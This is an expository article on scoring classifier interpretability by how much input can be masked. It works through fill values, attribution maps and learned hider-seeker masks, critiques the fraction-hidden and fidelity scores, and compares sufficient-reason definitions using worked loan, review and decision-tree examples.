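# Measuring interpretability by how much of its input a classifier needs

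## Classifiers, input masks and explanations

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It may label a photograph with one of a thousand object names, or a film review as "positive" or "negative". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers does not show why the network labelled a particular photograph a dog. Interpretability research looks for ways to explain such decisions. A simple one is to hide part of the input and run the classifier again. If the answer stays the same, the part still visible was enough to produce it. Some researchers have proposed measuring a classifier's interpretability by the share of its input it can do without.

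### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A classifier's input is a list of features. In a photograph the features are usually pixels, in a text they are words or pieces of words, and in a table of loan applicants they are the columns, such as income and debt. The output is a list of class probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is a typical example. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through eight layers of arithmetic and returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each kind of object in the ImageNet collection of photographs.

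Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples they held back. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, trained a network on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, which correctly classified 94.04% of another 10,000. Accuracy does not show which parts of a picture the network used. It might recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, and the answer would count as correct either way. Zeiler and Fergus hid parts of pictures to find out whether their network was locating the object or using the surroundings.

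### Hiding part of the input

An input mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature. A 1 leaves the feature visible and a 0 hides it. Tagaris and Stafylopatis (2020), in *Hide-and-Seek*, define it as a binary array with the same shape as the input. Write x for the input, m for the mask and "fill" for whatever goes into the hidden places. The masked input z is then

z = m·x + (1 − m)·fill

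The formula multiplies feature by feature, returning the real value where m is 1 and the fill value where m is 0.

Take an invented classifier that decides on loans from five features. It computes a score

s = 0.05·income − 0.1·debt + 0.1·years in job − 0.8·late payments − 1

with income and debt in thousands. It turns the score into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and approves the loan if p is above 0.5. The table also has a column for age, to which the classifier gives no weight. Here is one applicant, with a mask that hides three features and column averages as the fill:

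| Feature | Applicant (x) | Mask (m) | Fill | Masked input (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | 1 | 40 | 52 |
| Debt | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Years in job | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Age | 41 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

On the full row, the score is 1.1 and p is 0.75. On the masked row, the score is 1.0 and p is 0.73, so the answer is still yes. Income and late payments were enough for this decision when the hidden features were filled with averages. With all five features hidden, p falls to 0.23, so the averages alone did not produce the approval.

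Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that most models need every feature to make a prediction, so a researcher can only simulate removing a feature by putting something in its place. The 26 explanation methods they examined used zeros, grey pixels, blurring, content invented by a generative model, and random draws from the data, among other replacements. Blurring hides only part of the information, because a large, smooth object such as a mountain is still recognisable. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, used black patches for medical images, the made-up word UNKWORDS for text and column averages for tables.

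None of these fill values is a true blank. Filling with zeros turns the masked loan row into (52, 0, 0, 0, 0), a debt-free applicant aged zero, and p rises to 0.83, higher than on the full row. Masking the late payments with a zero would change nothing, since their real value is already 0. Sridhar and colleagues found the same problem in brain scans, some of which had black patches before masking. A fill value can reverse a classifier's answer even when the relevant evidence is left unmasked.

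### Attribution maps

Masks often come from another kind of explanation, the attribution map, which gives each feature a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. For images, researchers usually draw the map as a heat map over the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main ways of computing attribution maps. Most of these methods are designed so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a reference input. The reference input plays the same role as the fill.

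In the loan example the calculation is short because the classifier's score is a weighted sum. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Late payments contribute +1.6, income +0.6, debt +0.4, age 0 and years in the job −0.3. The total, 2.3, is the difference between the applicant's score of 1.1 and the all-average score of −1.2.

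We can turn the map into a mask by choosing a number k and keeping the k features with the highest scores. Setting k = 2 gives the mask in the table. With k = 1, only the late payments stay visible, and the classifier still approves, at p = 0.60.

One problem in turning a map into a mask is that the scores depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, splits the credit equally when the reference is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature when the reference is (1, 0). Neither result is a mistake, since each compares the input with a different reference.

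The other difficulty is that a map ranks features one at a time, while a mask selects a group. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state that one ranking yields the best group of every size if and only if the best group of n features is always contained in the best group of n + 1. Language easily violates this condition. Suppose that "dreadful" alone raises a review's negative probability to 0.6, while "not" and "good" have little effect separately but raise it to 0.9 together. The best single word is then not in the best pair, so no ranking can yield both.

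### From a grey square to learned masks

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the class probabilities at each position. For a picture of a dog with a ball, the most probable class was "pomeranian" at most positions and "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. The procedure has to try every position, and a fixed-size square suits objects of varying shape and scale badly, as Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) later objected in *NeuroMask*. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the sliding square with a search. They let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that small changes to the mask cause small changes in the class probability, and adjusted all the values together over 300 steps. They searched either for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers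 the probability, which they call the deletion game, or for the smallest region that keeps it high, the preservation game. NeuroMask uses a version of the preservation game, with a cost function that favours an unchanged prediction, few visible pixels and smooth, connected regions. Both methods need a new search for every picture. Phillips and colleagues instead kept the original classifier frozen and trained a second network to produce a mask in a single pass. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit this approach to work by Dabkowski and Gal in 2017. In Phillips and colleagues' test on film reviews, accuracy fell from 84.7% with the full text to 81.8% with masked text.

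Learned masks are more likely than the grey square to exploit odd patterns that a network happens to react to, because the search uses anything that moves the probability. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of covering the pole in the picture. To reduce this, they shifted the mask at random by a few pixels during the search and forced it to be coarse and smooth. This helps, but the finished mask then reflects their idea of a natural-looking deletion as well as the classifier's behaviour.

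### What a mask is used for

The most direct use is to explain one prediction. A bank could tell the applicant above that income and a clean payment record were enough for approval, with every other input set to its average.

Researchers also use masks to grade explanation methods, which need grading because they disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The usual test keeps the classifier fixed and reveals features in the order that an attribution map ranks them. Møller and colleagues define the insertion curve as the model's agreement with its original output after each step, and the grade as the curve's average height. For the loan applicant, using p as the measure, the ranking above gives 0.60, 0.73, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, an average of 0.74. The reverse ranking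 gives 0.18, 0.18, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.75, an average of 0.35. To produce a deletion curve, researchers remove the top-ranked features first, and a low average is good.

Masks can also be used to grade the classifier itself, and this use raises the hardest questions. Tagaris and Stafylopatis count a model as more interpretable the more of its input it can mark as irrelevant, and they use the fraction hidden as the score. There is some evidence that masks reflect differences between models. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran the same mask search on two image networks with different designs, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. The masks preserved the outputs about equally well, but the two networks often relied on different regions of the same picture.

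The score also depends on things other than the model, such as the ranking of the features. If a bank uses the good ranking for its loan classifier, one visible feature is enough for approval and the other four can stay hidden. With the reverse ranking, the same classifier approves only once all five are visible. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if the search for masks works equally well on both, which is hard to establish.

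Researchers also disagree about what "interpretable" means. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The loan classifier does very well by that definition because its whole rule fits on one line, and masking its input doesn't change that.

### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

An explanation can be true to the model without being useful to a reader, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the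 worst kind in that situation. An explanation can also be understandable without being plausible. Someone who learns that a network recognises boats by the water can understand the explanation and still find it a poor reason.

An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the answers and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could already tell how a model reasons would not need the explanation.

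Masking fits this advice, because the check consists of running the classifier again. The check shows only whether the classifier gives the same answer when the hidden part of the input is replaced with a particular fill. It does not establish how the classifier reached that answer, or whether a person can make sense of the visible part. A few dozen scattered pixels might preserve an answer and mean nothing to a person. Alzantot and colleagues added the smoothness term to NeuroMask for this reason, so that masks would show objects and their parts instead of stray pixels. The term can also leave pixels visible that the classifier does not need. They judged the masks easy to interpret from their own visual comparison with other methods, and left user surveys for later.

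*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) reports that explanation methods could do well on both faithfulness and plausibility in language tasks, although many researchers expect more faithful explanations to be less plausible. However, the study measured plausibility against explanations that GPT-4 wrote in the role of the expert, and agreement with a language model is weak evidence about what human readers understand.

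## The fraction of input hidden as an interpretability score

Tagaris and Stafylopatis built their score from a few short definitions. The central one is

I = hidden features / all input features

They call I the model's interpretability. It is 0 when the whole input is visible and 1 when all of it is hidden. They reason that a short explanation is easier to check than a long one, so a model that answers from less of its input gives a person less to check.

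Their example is a sentence of eleven words. A mask that hides six of them gives I = 6/11, or 0.55. Hiding eight gives 8/11 (0.73), and hiding nine gives 9/11 (0.82). To see what those numbers mean for a reader, take an invented film review of the same length, "The plot drags badly but I loved every minute of it", and a classifier that labels it positive under each of these masks:

| Visible part | Words hidden | I |
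|---|---|---|
| plot drags but I loved | 6 | 0.55 |
| loved every minute | 8 | 0.73 |
| loved it | 9 | 0.82 |

Only the first row, which has the lowest score, shows the complaint about the plot. If the classifier weighed the complaint against the praise, that row best describes its decision.

The wording of the paper's second definition does not match its formula. The wording defines interpretability as the share of the input that the model presents as its explanation, which would be 5/11 for the first mask. A model that shows everything would then get a perfect score, but the formula gives it zero. The example and the reported results follow the formula, so the wording is probably a slip.

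Hiding input usually costs accuracy, and a second number, fidelity, measures how much:

F = accuracy on masked inputs / accuracy of the same kind of model on full inputs

If a network is right 95% of the time on full pictures and its masked counterpart 90% of the time, F is 0.947. Tagaris and Stafylopatis then combine the two numbers in two ways, as a ratio, F/(F + I), and as an index, F·I. Some sample values:

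| F | I | F/(F + I) | F·I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The ratio measures only the balance between F and I. It is 0.5 whenever they are equal, so an excellent model and a useless one can have the same ratio. The index clearly separates those two models, but because it is a product, swapping F and I doesn't change it. The model in the third row shows half its input and is nearly as accurate as its unmasked counterpart, while the one in the fourth row has lost half its accuracy. They have the same index, though few people would call them equally good.

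### A network trained to hide its input

Tagaris and Stafylopatis then designed a model that does well on both numbers. It combines two networks that learn together. The hider is a selector, which chooses a mask for each input, and the seeker is a predictor, which classifies the masked input.

For each picture, the hider produces a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The network converts these numbers into a mask of zeros and ones. In the deterministic version, numbers above a threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. In the stochastic version, each number is the probability that its feature gets a 1. The network then multiplies the picture by the mask, and the seeker classifies what remains.

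The threshold is there because the seeker may still be able to read a partly hidden pixel. Suppose the hider multiplied every pixel by 0.01. The picture would look black to a person, and 99% of it would count as hidden if the score were the average mask value, but the seeker could multiply every pixel by 100 and recover the original. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) reports signs of this in COMET, a method with continuous masks. The classifier was evidently still using the dimmed pixels, because accuracy on small photographs was 94.35% with the original masks and 95.07% when the masks were inverted to make the supposedly unimportant pixels the bright ones.

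However, a threshold makes training harder. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how the error would change if each internal number moved slightly. If the hider gives a pixel the value 0.30, moving it to 0.31 leaves the pixel hidden and the error unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to improve the hider. Tagaris and Stafylopatis use approximate gradients instead. The simplest method uses the zeros and ones when the seeker makes its prediction, but computes the gradient as if there were no threshold. If the seeker would do better with more of that pixel, the hider's 0.30 goes up a little, and after enough such steps it crosses the threshold and the pixel appears. These gradients are computed for a slightly different network from the one in use, which can make training less stable.

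*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) reuses the names of the two parts but removes the threshold from training. Its mask values stay between 0 and 1, and each feature is a blend of its real value and a random draw from the data. This also avoids the problem with dimmed pixels, because a predictor can undo a multiplication by 0.1 but cannot subtract noise it has never seen. After training, a feature counts as important if its mask value is above 0.5.

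The network also needs a reason to hide anything. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two terms:

loss = α · classification error + (1 − α) · share of the input left visible

The classification error is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the seeker gives to the correct class. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Minimising it in that form would favour wrong answers.) The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the price of a visible pixel. Here are three invented masks for one picture of a digit with 784 pixels, where p is the seeker's probability for the correct digit:

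| α | 100 pixels visible, p = 0.99 | 12 pixels visible, p = 0.90 | None visible, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

At α = 0.9, the mask with 100 visible pixels has the lowest loss. At 0.5, the mask with 12 visible pixels is slightly better, and at 0.005, the loss is lowest when the mask hides everything and the classifier guesses. The fraction hidden therefore depends on the researcher's choice of α, as well as on the pictures and the network.

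The value of α matters most at the start of training. An untrained seeker guesses, so its error is about the same whatever its input, and hiding more pixels is the only quick way to reduce the loss. If the hider hides everything, the seeker receives blank pictures and has nothing to learn from. Tagaris and Stafylopatis avoid this by starting with a high α and lowering it gradually, so that the network learns first to classify and then to hide. Ellinson and colleagues credit them for the idea and use a version in which the weight on hiding grows with the square of the time elapsed, reaching only 1% of its final value after a tenth of the training and 25% at the halfway point. They report that this gave a lower final loss and markedly better results.

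### The 2020 results

Tagaris and Stafylopatis tested the method on three standard collections of small pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes. The last two columns of this table follow from their figures for F and I:

| Collection | F | I | Pixels visible | F·I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
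| MNIST | 98.83% | 98.46% | about 12 of 784 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.95% | 96.15% | about 39 of 1,024 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.46% | 95.51% | about 46 of 1,024 | 0.88 |

It is striking that a network can read a digit from a dozen pixels with almost no loss of accuracy, but this is partly because the pictures are mostly background. Roughly four-fifths of the pixels in an average MNIST picture are pure black, and Ellinson and colleagues list the 2020 method among those that fill hidden pixels with zero, which is black. Hiding only these black pixels therefore leaves the picture unchanged. This gives an I of about 0.8 with F equal to 1, and the seeker loses only what it could have learned from the mask. Raising I from 0.8 to 0.98 required hiding pixels that held ink. Photographs don't have this black background, so the CIFAR results are more impressive, even though the scores are lower.

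All three are also open to doubt because the hider processes the whole picture before selecting which pixels to hide, so the seeker might be able to get the label from the positions of the visible pixels alone.

Some training runs collapsed, and the paper mentions one with an I of 0.9978 and an F of 0.43. An I that high leaves about two pixels visible on pictures of either size. Judged by I alone, this network would be the most interpretable in the paper. The index, at 0.43, correctly places it far below the others.

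The paper's averages for the stochastic and deterministic versions contain an error. For the stochastic networks, the mean I is 0.65 and the mean F·I is 0.82. If F is never above 1, the mean F·I cannot exceed the mean I. To reach 0.82, the masked networks would have to be about 26% more accurate than the unmasked one. The deterministic averages have a smaller discrepancy. The highest F is 0.96 and the mean I is 0.80, so the mean F·I can be at most 0.77, but the reported value is 0.79. Rounding is too small to explain either gap. The averages may cover different sets of runs, for instance if only one of the means includes collapsed runs, but that is a guess. Until someone explains the discrepancies, the averages are a poor basis for preferring one kind of threshold.

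### What fidelity compares

Since F is a fraction, it can rise because the masked model is more accurate or because the unmasked model is less accurate. A masked network with 76% accuracy has an F of 0.80 against a baseline of 95% and 0.95 against a baseline of 80%, although its masks and answers are the same in both cases. Training the baseline carelessly can therefore improve F, and readers can detect this only if the paper also reports both accuracies.

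F can exceed 1. In one of Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests, on photographs in ten classes from the COCO collection, their masked classifier was right 89.53% of the time and the same type of classifier on full pictures was right 89.36% of the time, which makes F 1.002. The difference is well within the variation between their runs, so it suggests only that masking did not reduce accuracy. An F well above 1 would more likely mean that something was wrong with the baseline.

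A high F also does not mean that the masked model gives the same answers as the unmasked one. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of the inputs have an F of 1, even if they are never wrong on the same input and so disagree on 20% of them. This matters to someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use, because Hide-and-Seek trains a new seeker and its masks show what that seeker received. The masks are evidence about the older classifier only if someone checks that it agrees with the seeker case by case, or runs it on the masked inputs.

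Even for the new network, the mask explains only half of the process. The seeker does not receive the hidden pixels, so their values can affect its answer only through the mask. But the hider receives the whole picture when it chooses which pixels to hide, and the mask does not show why it chose them.

Unbalanced classes make a high index easy to get. Suppose that 90% of a bank's applicants repay their loans and that a good classifier, using every column, predicts repayment correctly 92% of the time. A program that hides every column and always predicts repayment is right 90% of the time. Its F is 0.978 and its I is 1, so its index is 0.978, which is higher than the index for MNIST in the table above. The program does indeed need no input, but it can't help an applicant who wants to know the reason for a refusal, because it predicts that everyone will repay. With ten equally common digits,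 always predicting the same digit gives an index of only about 0.1.

### Padding and resolution

The denominator of I is the size of the input, which often has little to do with the decision. If a network can classify a digit of 28 by 28 pixels from 12 of them, I is 98.5%. If the same digit is placed in the middle of a black picture of 56 by 56 pixels, the same 12 pixels are enough, but the total is now 3,136 and I rises to 99.6%, even though neither the network's behavior nor what the reader sees has changed. MNIST already contains some padding of this kind, because its makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed it in the larger frame. If only the pixels in the box were counted, 12 visible pixels would give an I of 97.0%.

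The change is just over one percentage point, but it cuts the visible share to about a quarter of its size, from 1.53% to 0.38%. Someone comparing two networks by their visible shares would conclude that one needed a quarter as much input as the other, when the only difference was a black border.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) helps explain why a reasonable-looking formula behaves like this. A list of numbers is sparse when a few large values hold most of the total. The paper tests fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, several of them borrowed from the study of wealth. One criterion, "Babies", requires that adding members with zero wealth increases sparsity. Padding adds zeros to a mask in the same way. A measure of concentration should rise when zeros are added, but a measure of interpretability should not, because a blank border makes nothing easier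 to understand.

Only one of the fifteen measures met all six criteria, the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For a mask of zeros and ones, the Gini index turns out to equal the fraction hidden. Hurley and Rickard's formula sorts the N values from smallest to largest, divides each by the total, multiplies it by a weight that depends on its rank, and subtracts twice the sum from 1. In a mask with k visible features, the zeros contribute nothing and each one is 1/k of the total. The weights for the ones are 0.5/N, 1.5/N and so on up to (k − 0.5)/N, and together they make k²/(2N). The result is

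Gini = 1 − 2 · (1/k) · k²/(2N) = 1 − k/N

which is I. So the formula is a good measure of how sparse a mask is. The weak step is the assumption that a sparser mask means a more interpretable model.

Another criterion, "Cloning", requires that duplicating every member leaves the score unchanged. I meets this requirement for a fixed mask. If software increases the digit's resolution by turning each pixel into a block of four, and the mask grows with it, 48 of 3,136 pixels are visible and I is still 98.5%. But one copy of each pixel is enough, so a hider trained on the larger pictures can drop the other three. This brings the count back to 12 and raises I to 99.6%, the same value that padding produced.

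Vandenhirtz and Vogt show how large this effect can be. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 224 pixels a side, so that each original pixel became a block of 49, and hid 80% of the pixels with an evenly spaced grid, regardless of the picture's content. A classifier given these pictures was right 94.56% of the time, compared with 95.79% for one given the full pictures, so F is 0.987. About ten pixels in each block were still visible, so hardly any of the original photograph's information was missing, even though I is 0.80.

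### Words, pixels and patches

The score I depends on what we choose to count as one feature. In the review above, a mask that hides "The plot drags badly" hides 4 of 11 words, 17 of 41 letters, or one of two clauses, so I is 0.36, 0.41 or 0.50 for the same visible text.

The range is wider for pictures. The 28 by 28 digit can be divided into 16 square patches, with a patch counted as hidden only if all its pixels are. I is then 15/16, or 0.94, if the 12 visible pixels all lie in one patch, and 4/16, or 0.25, if they lie in 12 different patches. Counting by pixels gives 0.985 in both cases. Colour adds another choice of what to count, because each pixel of a CIFAR photograph consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. A mask with a separate entry for each number could reach the reported 96.15% with 118 numbers visible, spread over as many as 118 pixels, whereas a mask with one entry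 per pixel would leave 39 pixels visible.

The score I also depends on how the table's designer chose its columns. The loan classifier from the previous section can approve its applicant on income and late payments alone, with three of five features hidden, so I is 0.6. If the bank adds five columns that the classifier ignores, I rises to 0.8. Splitting income into salary and other earnings would lower I, since the classifier would then need three columns instead of two.

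Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude from their grid that masks over single pixels are unsuitable for pictures. Their own method first divides each picture into about a hundred regions that follow its visible edges, and the selector then shows or hides whole regions. They still measure the visible part in pixels. If they counted regions, the selector could show more of the picture at the same score by choosing large ones. For example, showing only a region of sky that fills 40% of a photograph would give I = 0.99 by regions and I = 0.60 by pixels.

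Their results allow a direct test of the index, because they tried the grid and the chosen regions at the same level of hiding. ImageNet-9 is a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. The values of F·I are calculated from their accuracies:

| Photographs | Share visible | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, grid | Accuracy, regions | F·I, grid | F·I, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.79% | 94.56% | 94.45% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
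| COCO, ten classes | 40% | 89.36% | 86.79% | 89.53% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.22% | 70.66% | 68.70% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.45% | 93.89% | 94.42% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two methods score almost the same on the index, and the grid scores higher on ImageNet. But the grid is the same for every picture, so it cannot show what the classifier relied on in a particular photograph, while the regions do carry information about that. On ImageNet-9, 69% of the area they left visible lay on the object, compared with 39% for a random mask. This check is also imperfect, since a classifier may legitimately use the background. It does show that two sets of masks can have the same F and I but differ greatly in what a person could learn from them.

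### Checking which features remain visible

Together, F and I measure how much of the input is left and how well the model does with it. Neither depends on whether the visible features are the right ones. To test that, researchers need cases where they already know which features are right.

Ellinson and colleagues created such cases with eleven random numbers as the input and a yes-or-no label that follows a known rule. In one version, the eleventh number works as a switch. When it is negative, the label depends on the first two numbers, and otherwise it depends on the third to the sixth. The correct mask leaves three features visible in the first case and five in the second, including the switch, so the correct values of I are 8/11 and 6/11. A mask that hid nine features would have a higher I in either case, but it would hide something the label depends on. Ellinson and colleagues therefore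 measure how many of the important features the network found and how many of its choices were wrong, rather than using the fraction hidden as a grade. In this version, the network found 99% of the important features, and 4% of its choices were wrong.

Real data is harder because many columns nearly repeat each other. In another experiment, Ellinson and colleagues took records of credit-card customers, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and again generated the labels by known rules. Under one rule, their network found only 67% of the important columns, and 26% of the columns it chose were wrong. INVASE, an older method, made no mistakes. But their network predicted the labels better, scoring 0.885 to INVASE's 0.863 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When columns overlap, a model can predict well from the wrong ones, so a high F does not establish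 that the visible part contains the features that produced the label.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, build a check of this kind into the score. They study concept bottleneck models, which detect named concepts in a picture, such as a black wing or a red bill, and then classify the picture from those concepts. A sparse model switches off most concepts for any one picture, and the share it switches off corresponds to I, with concepts in place of pixels. Their score, also called Clarity, is the harmonic mean of this share, the model's accuracy, and its precision, which is the proportion of active concepts that human annotators also found in the picture. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so a model cannot make up for false concepts by using few concepts overall.

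Two of their models for recognising bird species show the difference that precision makes:

| Concepts come from | Accuracy | Share inactive | Accuracy × share inactive | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general image-and-text model | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| A predictor trained on labelled concepts | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The models score almost the same on the product of the first two numbers, which resembles F·I but uses plain accuracy. But in the first model, more than four out of five active concepts were false according to the annotators, so a reader would see a short list of features that the bird mostly did not have.

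Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge, from the active concepts alone, whether a model had classified a picture correctly. People's average confidence in each model had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, while sparsity, the share of inactive concepts, predicted it poorly. These correlations compare averages for whole models, and confidence in an answer differs from understanding it, so they are limited evidence that Clarity measures interpretability, though they do count against using sparsity alone. Precision is hard to measure in practice because it requires human labels for the concepts in every picture, which is why Panousis and Marcos tested only two collections, one of birds and one of scenes.

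## What it means for part of an input to be sufficient or necessary

Hiding a high fraction of the input indicates interpretability only if the visible part was enough to produce the classifier's answer. Researchers test this in several ways that are easy to confuse. For one small classifier and one input, some tests allow at most 1/3 of the input to be hidden, another allows 2/3, and yet another allows all of it.

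The classifier is a decision tree that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, took from a textbook. It predicts whether a user will read or skip a piece of writing. Its answer is "read" if the piece is short and either starts a new thread or has an author the user knows. With x1 = 1 for a short piece, x2 = 1 for a new thread and x3 = 1 for a known author, the rule is

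f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

The tree also has a fourth feature, the place of reading, which doesn't affect the answer. For a short piece by a known author that starts a new thread, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the answer is 1, or "read". The table shows how each possible mask affects that answer. For the last column, each hidden feature is set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss.

| Visible part | Answer with fill 0 | Answer with fill 1 | "Read" for every filling? | Chance of "read" with random filling |
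|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | skip | read | no | 0.375 |
| x1 | skip | read | no | 0.75 |
| x2 | skip | read | no | 0.5 |
| x3 | skip | read | no | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | read | read | yes | 1 |
| x1, x3 | read | read | yes | 1 |
| x2, x3 | skip | read | no | 0.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | read | read | yes | 1 |

### One fixed fill

The simplest test sets each hidden feature to a single fixed fill value and checks whether the top class stays the same. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a visible part that passes this test a "baseline sufficient reason". With fill 0, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} pass and no smaller set does, so the largest fraction that can be hidden is 1/3. With fill 1, the masked input is (1, 1, 1) whatever the mask, so the top class stays the same even when 100% of the input is hidden, although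 neither the rule nor the input has changed.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) handle this case differently. They fill hidden features with averages, and if the all-average input already gets the same decision, their method returns no explanation. They regard such a decision as a default that many inputs would receive, so it is hard to say what in this input was responsible. Tagaris and Stafylopatis's formula would give the same case a perfect score of 1.

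A fill can also unintentionally favour one class. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) found that a network that labels film reviews gave a positive label to the standard placeholder for unknown words. They therefore filled the gaps with the word "plate" to explain a review that the network had labelled positive.

Besides an unchanged top class, Carter and colleagues require the classifier's confidence in its decision to reach a threshold, τ. The threshold makes no difference for the reading classifier, which outputs only 0 or 1, but it does for the loan classifier from the first section. With hidden columns filled by their averages, the loan classifier's repayment probability was 0.60 with the best column visible, 0.73 with the best two and 0.80 with the best three. The bank can hide four of the five columns if τ is 0.5, three if it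 is 0.7, and only two if it is 0.75, the classifier's confidence on the full row. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore lowers the fraction hidden from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Every possible filling

A stricter test requires the same answer whatever the hidden features contain. Write x_S for the values of the visible set S and z for any values of the hidden features. Then S is sufficient if

f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every z

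Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call the minimal sets that pass this test prime-implicant explanations, after a term from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call them abductive explanations and extend the idea to any model that can be written as a set of constraints. One of their examples takes two integers and outputs 1 if at least one of them is positive. For the input (3, 2), fixing the first number at 3 is sufficient, and so is fixing the second at 2. Because no program could try every integer for the other number, their program proves that no value of it changes the output.

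An input can have several minimal sufficient sets of different sizes. Shih and colleagues describe an invented admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. A student who has all four has three minimal sufficient sets: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time application and exam; and first-time application, exam and grades. Dropping any feature from either set of three would allow a rejection, so both are minimal, although the set of two is smaller. A method that stops at the first minimal set it finds may therefore report a fraction hidden of 1/4 when 1/2 was possible.

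In the reading example, this test and the test with fill 0 accept the same sets because f is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn "read" into "skip". Filling with zeros is then the hardest case for a "read" answer, so a visible part that passes with zeros passes with every other filling. Shih and colleagues prove that for monotone classifiers the shortest sets under the two tests are the same.

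Without monotonicity, the gap can be wide. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from 16 votes in the US House of Representatives whether a member was a Republican or a Democrat. With every hidden vote set to "no", three of one Republican's seven yes-votes were enough for the classifier to answer "Republican", so the fraction hidden was 13/16, or 0.81. When the hidden votes could be anything, the smallest sufficient set had nine votes, five of them no-votes, and the fraction hidden was 7/16, or 0.44. The lower fraction is the safer description of this decision, because some of the 13 votes hidden in the fill-0 test could have changed the answer if the member had voted yes.

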